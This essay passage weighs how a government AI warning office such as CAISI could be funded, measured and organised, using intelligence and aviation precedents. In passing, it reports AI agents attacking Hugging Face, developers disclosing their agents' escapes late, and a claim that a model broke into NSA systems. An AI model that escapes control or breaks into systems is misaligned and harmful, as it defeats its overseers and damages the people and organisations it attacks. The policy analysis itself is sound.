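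Analysts can also be wrong without abusing anyone. In 1973 Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. When Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, analysts took this for an exercise. A junior officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the report on. Israel's leaders had counted on at least 48 hours' warning but got about ten, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

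The analysts had plenty of information about the troops, but they misread it because a single assumption made each new piece of evidence look harmless. An AI office could make a similar mistake if it assumed that a model that failed a laboratory test could not help a terrorist. If the office published that assumption, outside researchers could challenge it, whereas Siman-Tov could make his case only to his superior.

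### A budget of more than $100 billion

CAISI looks even less well funded next to the intelligence agencies than next to the NRC. The administration requested $115.5 billion for intelligence in 2026, with $81.9 billion for national programmes and $33.6 billion for military ones. That is about 7,700 times CAISI's budget, while the NRC's budget is 65 times CAISI's.

The larger ratio is very weak evidence of how much CAISI needs. The $115.5 billion pays for satellites, listening stations and thousands of people who follow armies, terrorists and foreign governments. CAISI can test a model that a developer has sent it without satellites. The government also keeps most of the breakdown secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to AI.

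Small intelligence offices are a closer match. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research has roughly 300 staff and collects almost no intelligence itself. In 2002, most other American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau disagreed, and it was right. It could do this with so few people because it could read what much larger agencies had collected. An AI office could stay fairly small in the same way, but only if developers or other agencies gave it good information. Even then, 300 people would be several times as many as CAISI's budget could pay for.

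### Measuring warnings

Since neither staff nor spending shows whether a warning body works, it makes more sense to measure the warnings.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Days between a warning and the harm it concerns | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face nine days after the attack began |
| Access | Share of leading models tested before release, how long testers had, and whether they could switch off safeguards | Up to 30 days under the federal scheme, if the developer agrees |
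| Effect on decisions | Share of findings that lead a company or an official to change something | CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June restrictions |
| Accuracy | How often warnings prove right, and how many harms nobody warned about | Outsiders cannot judge assessments that CAISI does not publish |

Lead time was poor in 2026. The public learned of the visa applications about five months after the first one. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that developers often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Such late reports could help prevent a repeat but came too late for the first victims.

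Testing new American models for dangerous abilities can give hospitals and software companies time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. They would have about five months if open-weight models gained those abilities as quickly as Kimi K3 caught up with GPT-5.3 Codex. Open-weight models may catch up faster or slower on particular skills than on overall scores, so testers would have to measure the delay for each hazard.

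Accuracy can also be measured. If an office issues 20 warnings that it calls 80 percent likely, about 16 should come true. In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence analyst Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts this way and found that the stated probabilities matched events well. The method works less well when a warning leads people to prevent the harm, because the warning then looks like a false alarm. It also needs many forecasts, so an office could use it for cyberattacks long before it could use it for pandemics.

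An office could easily improve some of these figures without making anyone safer. If it warned about everything, it would miss nothing, but officials would stop listening. Measuring the effect on decisions would help to show whether they had. But a single alarming briefing can have a large effect and still be partly wrong. In Persuasion, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama quotes a senator who told colleagues in June that, according to the head of the NSA, Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Experts later qualified the claim, but by then the politics of AI regulation had shifted.

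### One body or two?

A government could have one body that collects reports and issues warnings, and another that makes and enforces rules. Aviation suggests why separating them might help. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making the same mistake, but only that airline's pilots heard about it. The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the scheme in 1976. The FAA usually waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report to NASA within ten days.

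AI developers have similar reasons to stay silent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the October guidance asks them to share incidents and near misses with CAISI and an NSA centre. Neither body can punish them. But the Super Intelligence Force is also designing a reporting process, and its members include the chairman of the FTC, which is investigating several developers. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department has its own task force, which organises AI prosecutions and lawsuits and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to tell such a group as little as possible.

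A separate warning body would also have no past approvals to defend. If a regulator cleared a model and later found it was dangerous, announcing the danger would mean admitting its own mistake.

The main argument against separation is that agencies fail to share information. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one al-Qaeda member had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put them on a watch list until August 2001, and the FBI failed to find them before they helped hijack an airliner on 11 September. A body that can only issue warnings may also have no agency to send them to, since the United States has no regulator for frontier AI.

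Fukuyama suspects that AI needs a specialised regulator, and doubts that the NSA or the Defense or Commerce departments should take on the job. He cites Congress's decision to let a commission designed for railways regulate trucking, a business with very different economics. His argument counts against having an intelligence agency regulate AI, but leaves open whether the new regulator should also run the warning system.

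Separation seems most useful for confidential incident reports, because the power to punish discourages reporting, and for assessing foreign models, where that power does not exist. It seems less useful for testing American models before release. Those tests need guaranteed access and someone who can act on the results before the model goes on sale, so the regulator should have its own testers.

Congress could require a reply to a warning, whichever body issues it. The transport secretary must already respond within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules. Ninety days would be too long for a warning about a model due for release next month, so an AI law would need a much shorter deadline for urgent cases.
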